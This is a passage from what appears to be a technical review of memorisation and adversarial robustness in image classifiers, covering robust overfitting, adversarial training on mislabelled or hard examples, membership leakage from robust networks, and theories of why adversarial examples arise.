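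The table applies these formulas to n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms left out.

| Margin ratio r | Necessary for some datasets | Sufficient for all |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,300 | About the same |
| 0.018 | 6,400 | 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 47 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4 million | 29 billion |

A very small margin requires no extra parameters, but a large one requires many more. How many more is unclear, because the bounds differ by a factor of more than 10,000 at r = 0.5. The bounds also cover only robustness near the training points. A network can be robust there and still have adversarial examples near every new input.

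### Large networks that are still not robust

The law shows that a smooth fit of noisy data needs many parameters, but not that having many parameters is enough. Training could return a steep function even when the class contains a smooth one, and adding parameters might not help.

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved that a random-features model can fit noisy data without being robust, however many features it has. They studied the minimum-norm interpolator and measured its sensitivity at a new input x as ‖x‖·‖∇f(x)‖, which stays bounded as n and d grow if the model is robust. If the labels are noisy and the activation function has a nonzero average slope on Gaussian inputs, the sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6). The theorem assumes isoperimetry, more features than both n and d, and n below about d^(3/2).

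The growth is slow, since 50,000^(1/6) is only about 6. But the law's bound, √(nd/p), tends to zero as p grows, and the sensitivity does not shrink with it. In the proof, the number of features cancels because it appears both in the strength of the model's response to a new input and in the quantity that divides it. Adding random features brings the model closer to a fixed, infinitely wide model, which is itself steep.

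Neural tangent models can behave differently. Bombari and colleagues proved that if the activation function is even (ψ(−t) = ψ(t)), the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor. Such a model is robust once p is somewhat above nd, so for this class the necessary number of parameters is also sufficient. The theorem requires n to be at most of the order of the number of neurons, and the number of neurons to be at most of order d. It therefore does not cover CIFAR-10, where n is 50,000 and much larger than d.

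The symmetry matters for the same reason as in Dohmatob's results. An even activation function has an average slope of zero, which removes the model's linear response to small overlaps between a new input and the training inputs.

The difference appeared in experiments with Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions and between 400 and 1,600 examples. When the activation function was t², which is even, the sensitivity of both kinds of model kept falling as the models grew, but with tanh it levelled off. In the neural tangent model, the tanh plateau was about ten times as high as the values for t². The gap also appeared on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

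The positive theorem does not cover ReLU networks, the most common kind, because ReLU is not an even function. Neither theorem covers networks that learn new features during training. *Does Order Matter* (2026) tries to connect the law to robustness on new data, which is a separate step from bounding the slope of the fitted function.

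## Memorisation during adversarial training

Ordinary training fits the recorded labels only at the n training points, but adversarial training also searches for errors within distance ρ of each point, so a network has to fit the label throughout that ball. A narrow spike around an example is therefore no longer enough to memorise a wrong label. If a network does fit a wrong label throughout the ball, it misclassifies every new input there without any attack, and an attacker can move any input within 2ρ of the example into the misclassified region.

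Sometimes no classifier can fit all the balls. In the earlier example of 100 points on a line, with 10 flipped labels and ρ = 0.01, two balls overlap if their centres are less than 0.02 apart. A flipped point has on average about four other training points within that distance, mostly with the opposite label. A classifier makes the fewest errors by not fitting the flipped points, so adversarial training would push it towards the true rule.

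*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that different classes in real image datasets are much further apart than the usual perturbation radius. With this separation, a network with about nd parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension, can fit the whole perturbation ball around every example, including those with wrong labels.

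The definition of label memorisation extends to this setting. Let Bᵢ be the ball of radius ρ around xᵢ. The robust version is

$$\mathrm{mem}^{\rho}_i = \Pr_{f \sim A(S)}\big[f = y_i \text{ on all of } B_i\big] - \Pr_{f \sim A(S \setminus i)}\big[f = y_i \text{ on all of } B_i\big]$$

By the same argument as before, average label memorisation for robust predictions is roughly the accuracy under attack on training examples minus the accuracy under attack on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the perturbed training set. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 47% of attacked ones. Average label memorisation was therefore about 0.13 for ordinary predictions and 0.53 for robust ones, so the network's robustness depended on individual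 training examples about four times as much as its accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely raises test error much. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that longer adversarial training can substantially raise test error under attack. On CIFAR-10, this error fell to 43.2% shortly after they first reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It then rose to 51.4%, while the error on perturbed training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

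| Dataset | Largest change per pixel value | Lowest test error under attack (%) | Test error under attack at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

Reducing the learning rate more gradually smoothed the learning curves but did not remove robust overfitting. Wider networks had lower error under attack, both at the best point in training and at the end, but their error still rose between the two. Larger networks thus reduce this error while longer training increases it, so robust overfitting is separate from double descent.

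The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them throughout training and kept the weights that did best on them. A ResNet18 chosen this way had a test error of 46.9% under attack, and the lowest at any point in training was 46.7%. Without early stopping, the same network ended at 55.2% with tuned weight decay, 49.1% with mixup (training on blends of two images) and 48.8% with cutout (hiding part of each image).

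Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, had a reported error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues matched this with ordinary adversarial training by stopping it early. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

### Random labels under attack

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) repeated the random-label experiment with perturbed pictures. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. With true labels, both standard adversarial training and TRADES reached almost 100% training accuracy under attack. With random labels, TRADES still did, but standard adversarial training failed to converge.

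The network therefore had the capacity to fit a random label throughout every ball. The difference lies in the loss. TRADES minimises

$$\ell(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} D\big(f_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where D measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the attack adds δ, and β sets the weight of this term. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. During the first 25 passes, accuracy on unaltered pictures began to rise while accuracy under attack did not, so the network first fitted the points and later extended each label to the surrounding ball.

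Standard adversarial training has to fit perturbed images from the start, and these images change whenever the weights do. Dong and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the gradient can change between two sets of weights. It equals the bound for ordinary training plus 2ρK, where K limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. The extra term does not shrink with the distance between the weights, so the bound allows abrupt changes in the gradient even over small steps. Dong and colleagues also measured abrupt changes near the starting weights.

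A further experiment by Dong and colleagues supports the explanation. When they began with the ordinary loss and gradually replaced it with the adversarial one, training on random labels converged. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the radius had not made it converge. Adversarial training can therefore fail to fit wrong labels because of optimisation problems, even when the network is large enough to fit them.

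### What robust training leaves unfitted

To study which examples adversarially trained networks get wrong, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's training images. An ordinary network fitted them all, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

Almost all the network's errors were on randomised examples, but it still fitted most of the noise. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, so about 9,000 received random labels, and about 8,100 of those labels were wrong. The network failed to fit at most 994 of the wrong labels, or about 12%. In the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, networks trained with standard adversarial training or TRADES fitted none of the mislabelled pictures that Sanyal and colleagues had identified, whereas ordinary networks fitted them.

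Robust training also left some correctly labelled examples unfitted. On CIFAR-10, the training pictures that only the robust network misclassified had higher label memorisation than average, as expected of rare examples. Sanyal and colleagues also found pairs of similar training and test pictures that an ordinary network classified correctly and a robust one got wrong. They searched for these pairs by hand, so the pairs illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

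In a two-dimensional experiment, the data lay in circles of different sizes, each with one label. The adversarially trained model did not fit the smallest circles but left a wide margin around the large ones. The ordinarily trained model classified every circle correctly, but its decision boundary passed very close to many of them. A robust learner can thus protect larger groups by treating the small groups near them as noise.

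However, failure to memorise rare examples does not explain most of the lost accuracy. The table gives Sanyal and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, with the gap added.

| Radius ρ in training (Euclidean) | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98 | 95.25 | 4.7 |
| 0.25 | 97.23 | 92.77 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 86.03 | 81.62 | 4.4 |

Robust training lowered both training and test accuracy by about 14 points, so the gap between them, which is roughly the average label memorisation, hardly changed. If robust training had only stopped the network from memorising, training accuracy would have fallen much more than test accuracy. Most of the training images that the network no longer fitted were therefore of kinds that it could no longer predict on new data either.

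### Rare examples and the need for more data

Other networks fit their rare examples even when those examples are adversarially perturbed. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-100 and called a training picture atypical if its label memorisation was above 0.15. About 40% of the training set met this criterion. By the end of adversarial training, the networks had fitted nearly all the unaltered atypical pictures. A ResNet18 also classified about 80% of the perturbed ones correctly, and a larger network classified nearly all of them correctly.

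Atypical test pictures are those whose classification depends strongly on a particular atypical training picture. The networks' accuracy on them rose gradually to about 40% during training when there was no attack, but stayed near 10% under attack. Fitting the atypical training pictures therefore helped the networks recognise similar new pictures but barely helped them resist attacks on those pictures.

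A model by Schmidt and colleagues suggests why. Inputs in the two classes have means θ\* and −θ\*, where each coordinate of θ\* is about 1 in size, plus independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner averages yᵢxᵢ over its n examples to get a weight vector w, and classifies a new x by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. Noise in w mostly cancels out in this sum. An attacker who can change each coordinate by ρ, however, can lower the score by

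$$\rho\,\big(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_d|\big)$$

and here the noise doesn't cancel, because every term is positive. The table shows a calculation for d = 3,072 and σ = 5.

| Training examples | Error without an attack | Error under attack with ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | About 50% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 8% |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 0.01% |

When σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), one example is enough for 99% accuracy, and on the order of ρ²√d examples are enough for 99% accuracy under attack. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can reach this accuracy under attack with far fewer examples. If σ is of order d^(1/4) and n is below a constant times ρ²√d/log d, the expected error under attack is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to the error rate of random guessing.

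A rare kind of picture with a single training example resembles the first row of the table. Xu and colleagues explain their results by saying that one example can be enough to recognise others of its kind, but not nearly enough to do so robustly. More data helps in practice. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier, and with early stopping the lowest error under attack fell from 46.7% to 40.2%.

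Robustness does not always require more data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all −1 or 1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to −1 or 1 needs only one example, because rounding removes the perturbation. Rounding pixels to black or white also made networks much more robust on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are already one or the other, but photographs have no such simple correction.

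### Rare examples that harm common ones

Xu and colleagues also adversarially trained networks on all the typical pictures in CIFAR-100 plus none, some or all of the atypical ones. Without the atypical pictures, a ResNet18 classified 92% of typical test pictures correctly, and 52% under attack. With all of them, these figures fell to 85% and 44%, even though the training set was much larger. Adding the atypical pictures did not cause this problem in ordinary training.

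They attribute this to some atypical pictures resembling another class. For example, one CIFAR-100 picture of a plate looks much like an apple. An ordinary network can memorise it as an exception, but an adversarially trained one has to classify every slightly perturbed version of it as a plate too, using features that the network also needs for recognising apples.

Their supporting measurement is hard to interpret. The "cosine distance" they report between the representations of different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 as they added atypical pictures, and they take this to mean that the classes moved closer together. But their formula is for cosine similarity, and a fall in similarity would mean that the classes moved further apart. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence that atypical pictures do harm, though they don't establish why.

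Under adversarial training, memorising rare examples still improves ordinary accuracy, but it adds almost no robustness on rare pictures and can reduce robustness on common ones. This conflicts with the long-tail argument for memorising rare examples.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off on CIFAR-10. They ranked the 50,000 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, then removed the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest before adversarial training.

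| Training set | Test accuracy (%) | Test accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

The hardest images raised accuracy by 2.5 points but lowered robustness by 1.6 points. The easiest did not raise accuracy but raised robustness by 2.1 points. This fits the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which a few examples of a common kind are enough for accuracy, but more of them still improve robustness.

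### Hard examples as a cause of robust overfitting

In Lee and colleagues' adversarial training runs, accuracy on attacked test images began to fall after the learning rate dropped, just as the network started to fit the hardest training images. Accuracy on the easiest training images did not change at that point. The timing suggests that robust overfitting comes from memorising hard examples.

They then trained networks with and without the 5,000 hardest pictures and attacked those pictures. Accuracy on them was as high as 100% if the network had trained on them and 0% if it had not, so robust label memorisation was close to its maximum. The 0% is partly due to how the pictures were selected, since they were the hardest for networks to learn.

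Another test avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest pictures random labels and repeated the adversarial training. Accuracy under attack hardly changed, although ordinary accuracy fell. Giving random labels to the 5,000 easiest pictures instead reduced both kinds of accuracy. The correct labels of the hardest pictures therefore contributed almost nothing to robustness.

Hard pictures contain patterns that predict the label well but that small perturbations can destroy. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest pictures gave a test accuracy of 77.60%, almost the same as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest pictures gave just 19.92%, and 8.68% under attack, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among 10 classes. Adversarial training on the easiest gave 61.63%, and 39.56% under attack.

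Lee and colleagues turn this into a linear model. Normal examples have one coordinate that is too strong for the attack to overturn, and many weak ones that the attack can. Hard examples lack the strong coordinate and have a "memorisation feature" instead, which is strong in training examples but weak in new ones. They prove two results about adding hard examples to adversarial training:

- Accuracy on normal examples falls, both with and without an attack.
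- Accuracy on new hard examples rises without an attack and falls under attack.

The second result follows closely from the assumption that the memorised feature is weak in new examples. The first result depends on a constant term in the classifier. If that term is zero, putting more weight on the memorisation feature does not change any decision about normal examples, because the feature is zero for all of them. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorems.

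Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the labels. Some pictures lie close to a class boundary, so the model should be uncertain about perturbed versions of them, but standard labels train it to be fully confident. Penalising overconfident predictions removed much of the robust overfitting in their experiments. The two explanations are compatible, since fully confident labels are often least appropriate for hard pictures. Lee and colleagues likewise recommend giving harder examples softer labels instead of removing them, partly because removing more than about a fifth of the training set reduced robustness.

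### A few examples that a network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026) proved in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* that a few such examples can ruin robustness on new data. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10 with six robust training methods and found the training pictures that every network got wrong at its most robust point in training. There were 8,979 of these for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. The larger network can therefore robustly learn most of the pictures that were too hard for the smaller ones.

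In their theoretical model, an input consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal of strength α that reveals the label, and the others contain random noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. A few training examples carry their signal in a direction to which the two-layer network cannot respond. Adversarial training then goes through these stages:

- The network learns the signal it can represent. The examples that carry it soon have a low loss and stop affecting the weights.
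- The other examples still have a high loss. Only their noise patches allow the network to fit them.
- The weights grow in the direction of that noise until the network has memorised at least one of these examples.
- At test time, an attacker adds the stored noise pattern to a new input and overpowers the signal.

If every training example carries a signal that the network can learn, the error under attack on new inputs tends to zero. If the training set includes between a constant number and about log d unlearnable examples, this error is at least 1/2 − o(1), even on new inputs that carry the learnable signal. In simulations, the networks reached 100% training accuracy under attack, but their test accuracy under attack collapsed.

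Stored noise can be harmless when there is no attack. Suppose a weight vector points along a stored noise patch and gives it a response of 1. Its response to a fresh noise patch is about 1/√d. An attacker who can change each coordinate by ρ can alter the response by about 0.8ρ/σ, which is more than about 0.8 because the theorem assumes that ρ is larger than σ. The minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression is fragile for the same reason.

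In the proof, the attack used in training can alter only the signal patch, whereas the attack at test time can alter every patch. Lee and Chung regard this restriction as an idealisation that makes the failure more telling. But under it the network never trains against the perturbations that make it fail, and training against them might make it less likely to store noise.

Their experiments on real images don't have this limitation. They replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones and trained ResNet-18 networks against ordinary attacks. Robust overfitting worsened as the share of unlearnable images grew.

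They also tested adversarial distillation, in which a network learns from the predicted probabilities of another robust network, its teacher. Averaged over five versions of the method, the student's accuracy under attack fell 7.23 points from its peak when the teacher was confident on the unlearnable pictures, but only 0.53 points when the teacher was uncertain about them. The two teachers differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But across many published teachers, the more uncertain ones also produced more robust students.

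### When overfitting perturbed data stays benign

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, reach a more favourable conclusion from similar data. Their network is a simplified vision transformer with one attention layer, which decides how much weight to give each patch. One patch of every input is a signal vector μ that depends on the class, and the others are noise with standard deviation σ. After adversarial training has brought the training loss under attack close to zero, the error under attack on new inputs is at most

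$$\exp\Big(-C\,\frac{(\lVert\mu\rVert-\rho)^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where C is a constant and ρ limits the Euclidean change to each patch. Let s = ‖μ‖/(σ√d) be the signal-to-noise ratio. The bound holds in two cases:

- For small perturbations, ns² must be at least a constant. The attention layer learns to focus on the signal.
- For perturbations closer in size to the signal, ns² must be at least of order 1/ε, where ε is the target training loss. The attention stays uniform, and the transformer behaves like a linear model.

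Once ρ reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has an error of at least 25% under attack.

Neither theory includes wrong labels, and both need d to be at least of order n². For CIFAR-10, n² is 2.5 billion, while d is 3,072. The main differences between the theories are as follows.

| Assumption | Lee and Chung | Zhang, Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with a signal the network can learn | All but a few | All |
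| Attack during training | Changes the signal patch only | Changes every patch |
| Size of the attack at test time | More than σ in every coordinate | Less than ‖μ‖ in Euclidean distance per patch |
| Error under attack on new inputs | At least about 1/2 | Close to 0 |

Lee and Chung assume a signal-to-noise ratio of at least about n^(−1/3), which makes ns² at least n^(1/3) and so satisfies the first condition for benign overfitting. A weak signal therefore doesn't explain the failure in their theory, which also predicts success when every example carries the learnable signal. This suggests that the opposite conclusions come mainly from the few examples that the network can fit only by storing noise.

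Training examples that the true signal cannot fit need not prevent generalisation if the signal is strong enough. Chen and colleagues' earlier theorem on adversarially trained linear classifiers allows wrong labels, which are examples of this kind. But according to Zhang, Ding and colleagues, the theorem assumes that the length of the signal vector grows as a power of the input dimension d.

The experiments on vision transformers mainly test the theorem's own conditions. On artificial data with 1,024 dimensions and at most 22 training examples, accuracy under attack rose from low to high roughly where ns² passed a constant. The experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet added noise to the pictures to control the signal-to-noise ratio. The robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found in standard datasets suggests that some real pictures lack a signal that the network can learn robustly.

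### Larger networks for robustness on new data

More data may not be enough if the network is too small to represent a robust rule. Li, Jin and colleagues prove that such a rule can require exponentially many parameters in d, even when a single linear threshold classifies the data perfectly. Their construction has three steps:

- Place points on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with K positions along each, and give every point an arbitrary label.
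- Set the last coordinate slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below 1/2 for the other. A linear classifier can now read off the label from this coordinate.
- Let the attacker make changes large enough to erase that difference but much smaller than the grid spacing. A robust classifier then has to know the labels of most of the K^(d−1) grid points from their positions alone.

A network with p parameters can produce only a limited number of labellings, so for some choice of labels the error under attack stays above a constant unless p is at least of order K^((d−1)/6). For K = 2 and d = 784, the dimension of MNIST, this bound is about 10³⁹ parameters. Fitting the balls around n training examples takes only about nd parameters, so a network can have zero training error under attack and still be far too small to be robust on new data.

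The labels in this construction follow no pattern, so a robust classifier has to memorise an exponentially long list of them. Real classes have far more structure. Li, Jin and colleagues show that if the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required network size is exponential in roughly k instead of d, and they cite an estimate of k at about 10 for MNIST. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified about three quarters of attacked test images, so networks of practical size can represent a fairly robust rule for those images.

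Larger networks seem to do better in practice. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, wider networks had lower error under attack, and in those by Lee and Chung, larger architectures had fewer unlearnable pictures. Neither result shows that the required size is exponential.

### Membership leakage from robust networks

Adversarial training also makes it easier to tell which examples a network trained on. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six robust training methods, three of which come with a provable bound on the loss under adversarial attack. All six increased the success of membership attacks.

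The measure of success was the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing. With adversarial training, the advantage was up to 2 times as large as with ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 times on the Yale Face dataset.

The simple attack that classifies every correctly predicted example as a training example has an advantage equal to the gap between training and test accuracy. Song and colleagues used two CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry and colleagues. The gap was 5 percentage points with ordinary training (100% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy) and 12 points with adversarial training (99% and 87%).

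An attacker can learn more by perturbing the picture first, because robust predictions depend more on the individual training example. For the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues, answering "training example" whenever an adversarial perturbation fails to change the prediction would give an advantage of about 53 points. Song and colleagues used this idea in two new membership attacks, which were more accurate than one based on the network's confidence on unaltered pictures.

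This is compatible with the finding by Sanyal and colleagues that robust training leaves some wrong labels unfitted. A network can fail to fit a few hundred mislabelled pictures and still leak more information about the thousands it does fit, because keeping the label constant throughout a ball around an example leaves a clearer trace of that example. Since the leakage grows with the gap between training and test performance under attack, early stopping should reduce both leakage and robust overfitting.

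## Causes of adversarial examples other than memorisation

Fitting wrong labels makes a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, but it can't fully explain them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had 0.00% accuracy when a strong attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 255. The few wrong labels in the original dataset are unlikely to explain this fall to zero, since Paleka and Sanyal's network stayed almost as robust after fitting many more human labelling errors.

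Networks that learn mostly without labels are vulnerable too. Li and colleagues tried to remove fragile patterns from CIFAR-10 pictures, trained encoders on the resulting pictures without labels, and used labels only for a linear classifier on top. Under the same attack, accuracy was 0.23% for an encoder trained to match altered copies of a picture and 2.73% for one trained to fill in hidden patches.

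The evidence from early stopping is mixed. It helped in the small MNIST problem of Sanyal and colleagues, but the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of Rice and colleagues still had 43% error under attack when stopped at their best point. An ordinary network stopped equally early is unlikely to be more robust.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) notes that a network's decision boundary is far from a typical input in most random directions but very close in a few. The main explanations other than memorisation differ on where those few directions come from.

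### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label on new data but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature φ as any function from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of ±1, a feature is useful if the first quantity below is positive, and robust if the second is positive too:

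$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\varphi(x)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\Big]$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network has no reason to avoid such features.

Their main experiment tests whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from:

- Take a training picture, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
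- Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
- Label the altered picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
- Train a new network on a whole dataset of such pictures, then test it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

In one version, the new class was chosen at random. In the other, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

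| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, same new class for the whole original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most informative. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relies on visible shapes will label new dogs as cats, and its test accuracy will be close to zero. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the network learned mostly from the perturbations, and that the patterns in them also occur in ordinary pictures of the new class, so they are not quirks of individual training examples.

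Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They started from unrelated pictures and changed them until an adversarially trained network represented them like the original training pictures. A classifier trained on the altered pictures in the ordinary way was fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. This suggests that vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on the data as well as on the training method.

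Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures. Those examples must have another cause. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Gabriel Goh's finding that robust features leak some information into the randomly relabelled set, but only enough to produce a small amount of accuracy.

Li and colleagues object that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to supervised learning. For each of four training methods, they divided the accuracy on robust or non-robust features by the accuracy on natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 in supervised learning but 0.07 in contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of a picture. Adversarial examples also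 transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between training methods.

This objection limits the theory without refuting it, because a pattern that is useless for filling in hidden patches can still make a supervised classifier fragile. Li and colleagues' other objection is more damaging. Under a stronger attack with a Euclidean radius of 0.5, networks trained on the supposedly robust CIFAR-10 pictures were only 14% to 19% accurate. Removing non-robust features this way therefore leaves most of the vulnerability in place, either because the removal was incomplete or because the features weren't the only cause.

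### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Avoiding fragile features costs accuracy if they carry information that robust features lack. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this trade-off exists in a simple setting. The following example works in the same way. Labels are ±1, and each input has two kinds of coordinate:

- One strong coordinate equals the label with probability 0.9 and its opposite otherwise.
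- Each of 10,000 weak coordinates equals 0.03 times the label, plus independent noise with standard deviation 1.

The average of the weak coordinates has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.06 shifts the mean to −0.03y, which reduces accuracy to 0.13%. The strong coordinate alone gives 90% accuracy with or without the attack.

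No classifier can avoid the trade-off here. After the attack, an input with label 1 and a correct strong coordinate looks exactly like an ordinary input with label −1 and a wrong strong coordinate. Ordinary inputs with a wrong strong coordinate make up 10% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy gets at least 90% of them right. It therefore gets at least 90% of the attacked inputs that look like them wrong, and its accuracy under attack is at most 9%.

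This does not depend on memorisation, because the argument holds even with unlimited data. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) gives a similar example, in which the best possible classifier is 94.4% accurate without an attack, while a robust one is 88.0% accurate with or without one.

Early measurements seemed to show the same trade-off in real networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and fitted a curve relating their accuracy to the size of the change needed to fool them. According to that curve, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% reduces the change needed per pixel by about two thirds. But the comparison was between different models, so it doesn't show that a single model has to give up robustness to gain accuracy.

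Sanyal and colleagues object that in the setting of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can separate the classes after an attack. If two classes are more than 2ρ apart, an input moved by up to ρ is still closer to its own class, so choosing the nearest class is both accurate and robust. They cite a finding by Yang and colleagues (2020) that real image classes are well separated in pixel space, in which case the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not a property of the images.

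If the classes are separated, a robust and accurate rule exists, but training may not find it. The rule may also need far more data or parameters, as in the constructions by Schmidt and colleagues and by Li, Jin and colleagues. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which standard losses lead to an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and robust. A similar failure could explain why robust image classifiers have been less accurate than ordinary ones.

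### The bias of gradient descent

Two theoretical papers show that gradient descent can converge to a fragile solution even when a robust one fits the data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for certain two-layer ReLU networks. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) shows that networks trained on clustered data with nearly orthogonal cluster centres predict new cases well but are highly vulnerable to small perturbations.

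A linear calculation gives the idea. Suppose there are 100 clusters with centres μⱼ of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and half have the label 1 and half −1. Gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest weight vector that gives each centre its label:

$$w = y_1\mu_1 + y_2\mu_2 + \dots + y_{100}\,\mu_{100}$$

This vector has length 10. The score at each centre is only 1 or −1, so moving a centre by just over 0.1 against its label changes the decision. Yet centres with different labels are 1.41 apart. A robust alternative is

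$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{100} y_j\,\max\big(0,\ \langle\mu_j,x\rangle-\tfrac12\big)$$

At a cluster's centre, only that cluster's unit is active. A change smaller than 1/2 cannot switch it off or activate another unit, so the decision stays the same. With 10,000 clusters, the linear rule fails at a distance of 0.01, while the alternative is still safe up to 1/2.

All the labels in this example are correct, and each cluster can contain any number of training examples. The fragility comes from adding up 100 useful directions, all of which respond to small changes. The robust rule uses thresholds that filter out those changes.

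The theorems cover shallow networks and very regular data, so they don't show how strong this bias is in image classifiers. Sanyal and colleagues found something similar in three small networks trained on two-dimensional data. The networks' decision boundaries were much simpler than a nearest-neighbour classifier's and passed closer to the data. The training method can't be the only cause, because in experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary training on altered pictures produced more robust networks than ordinary training on the original ones.

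### The choice of representation

A learner may also miss a robust rule because its representation makes a fragile rule easier to express. Sanyal and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in the plane. An input's label depends on whether a + b is even or odd, where (a, b) is the nearest grid point. The data lie only near points of the form (a, a), where the sum is even, and (a, a + 1), where it is odd.

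These points form two parallel diagonals, so the data can be classified perfectly by a straight line between them, or by the parity rule, which rounds both coordinates and checks whether their sum is even. For data exactly on the grid points, the diagonals are 0.71 apart, so no straight line can be more than 0.35 from both. The parity rule's nearest boundary is 0.5 from each point. For ρ = 0.4, the line halfway between the diagonals is vulnerable at every point, while the parity rule has an adversarial risk of zero.

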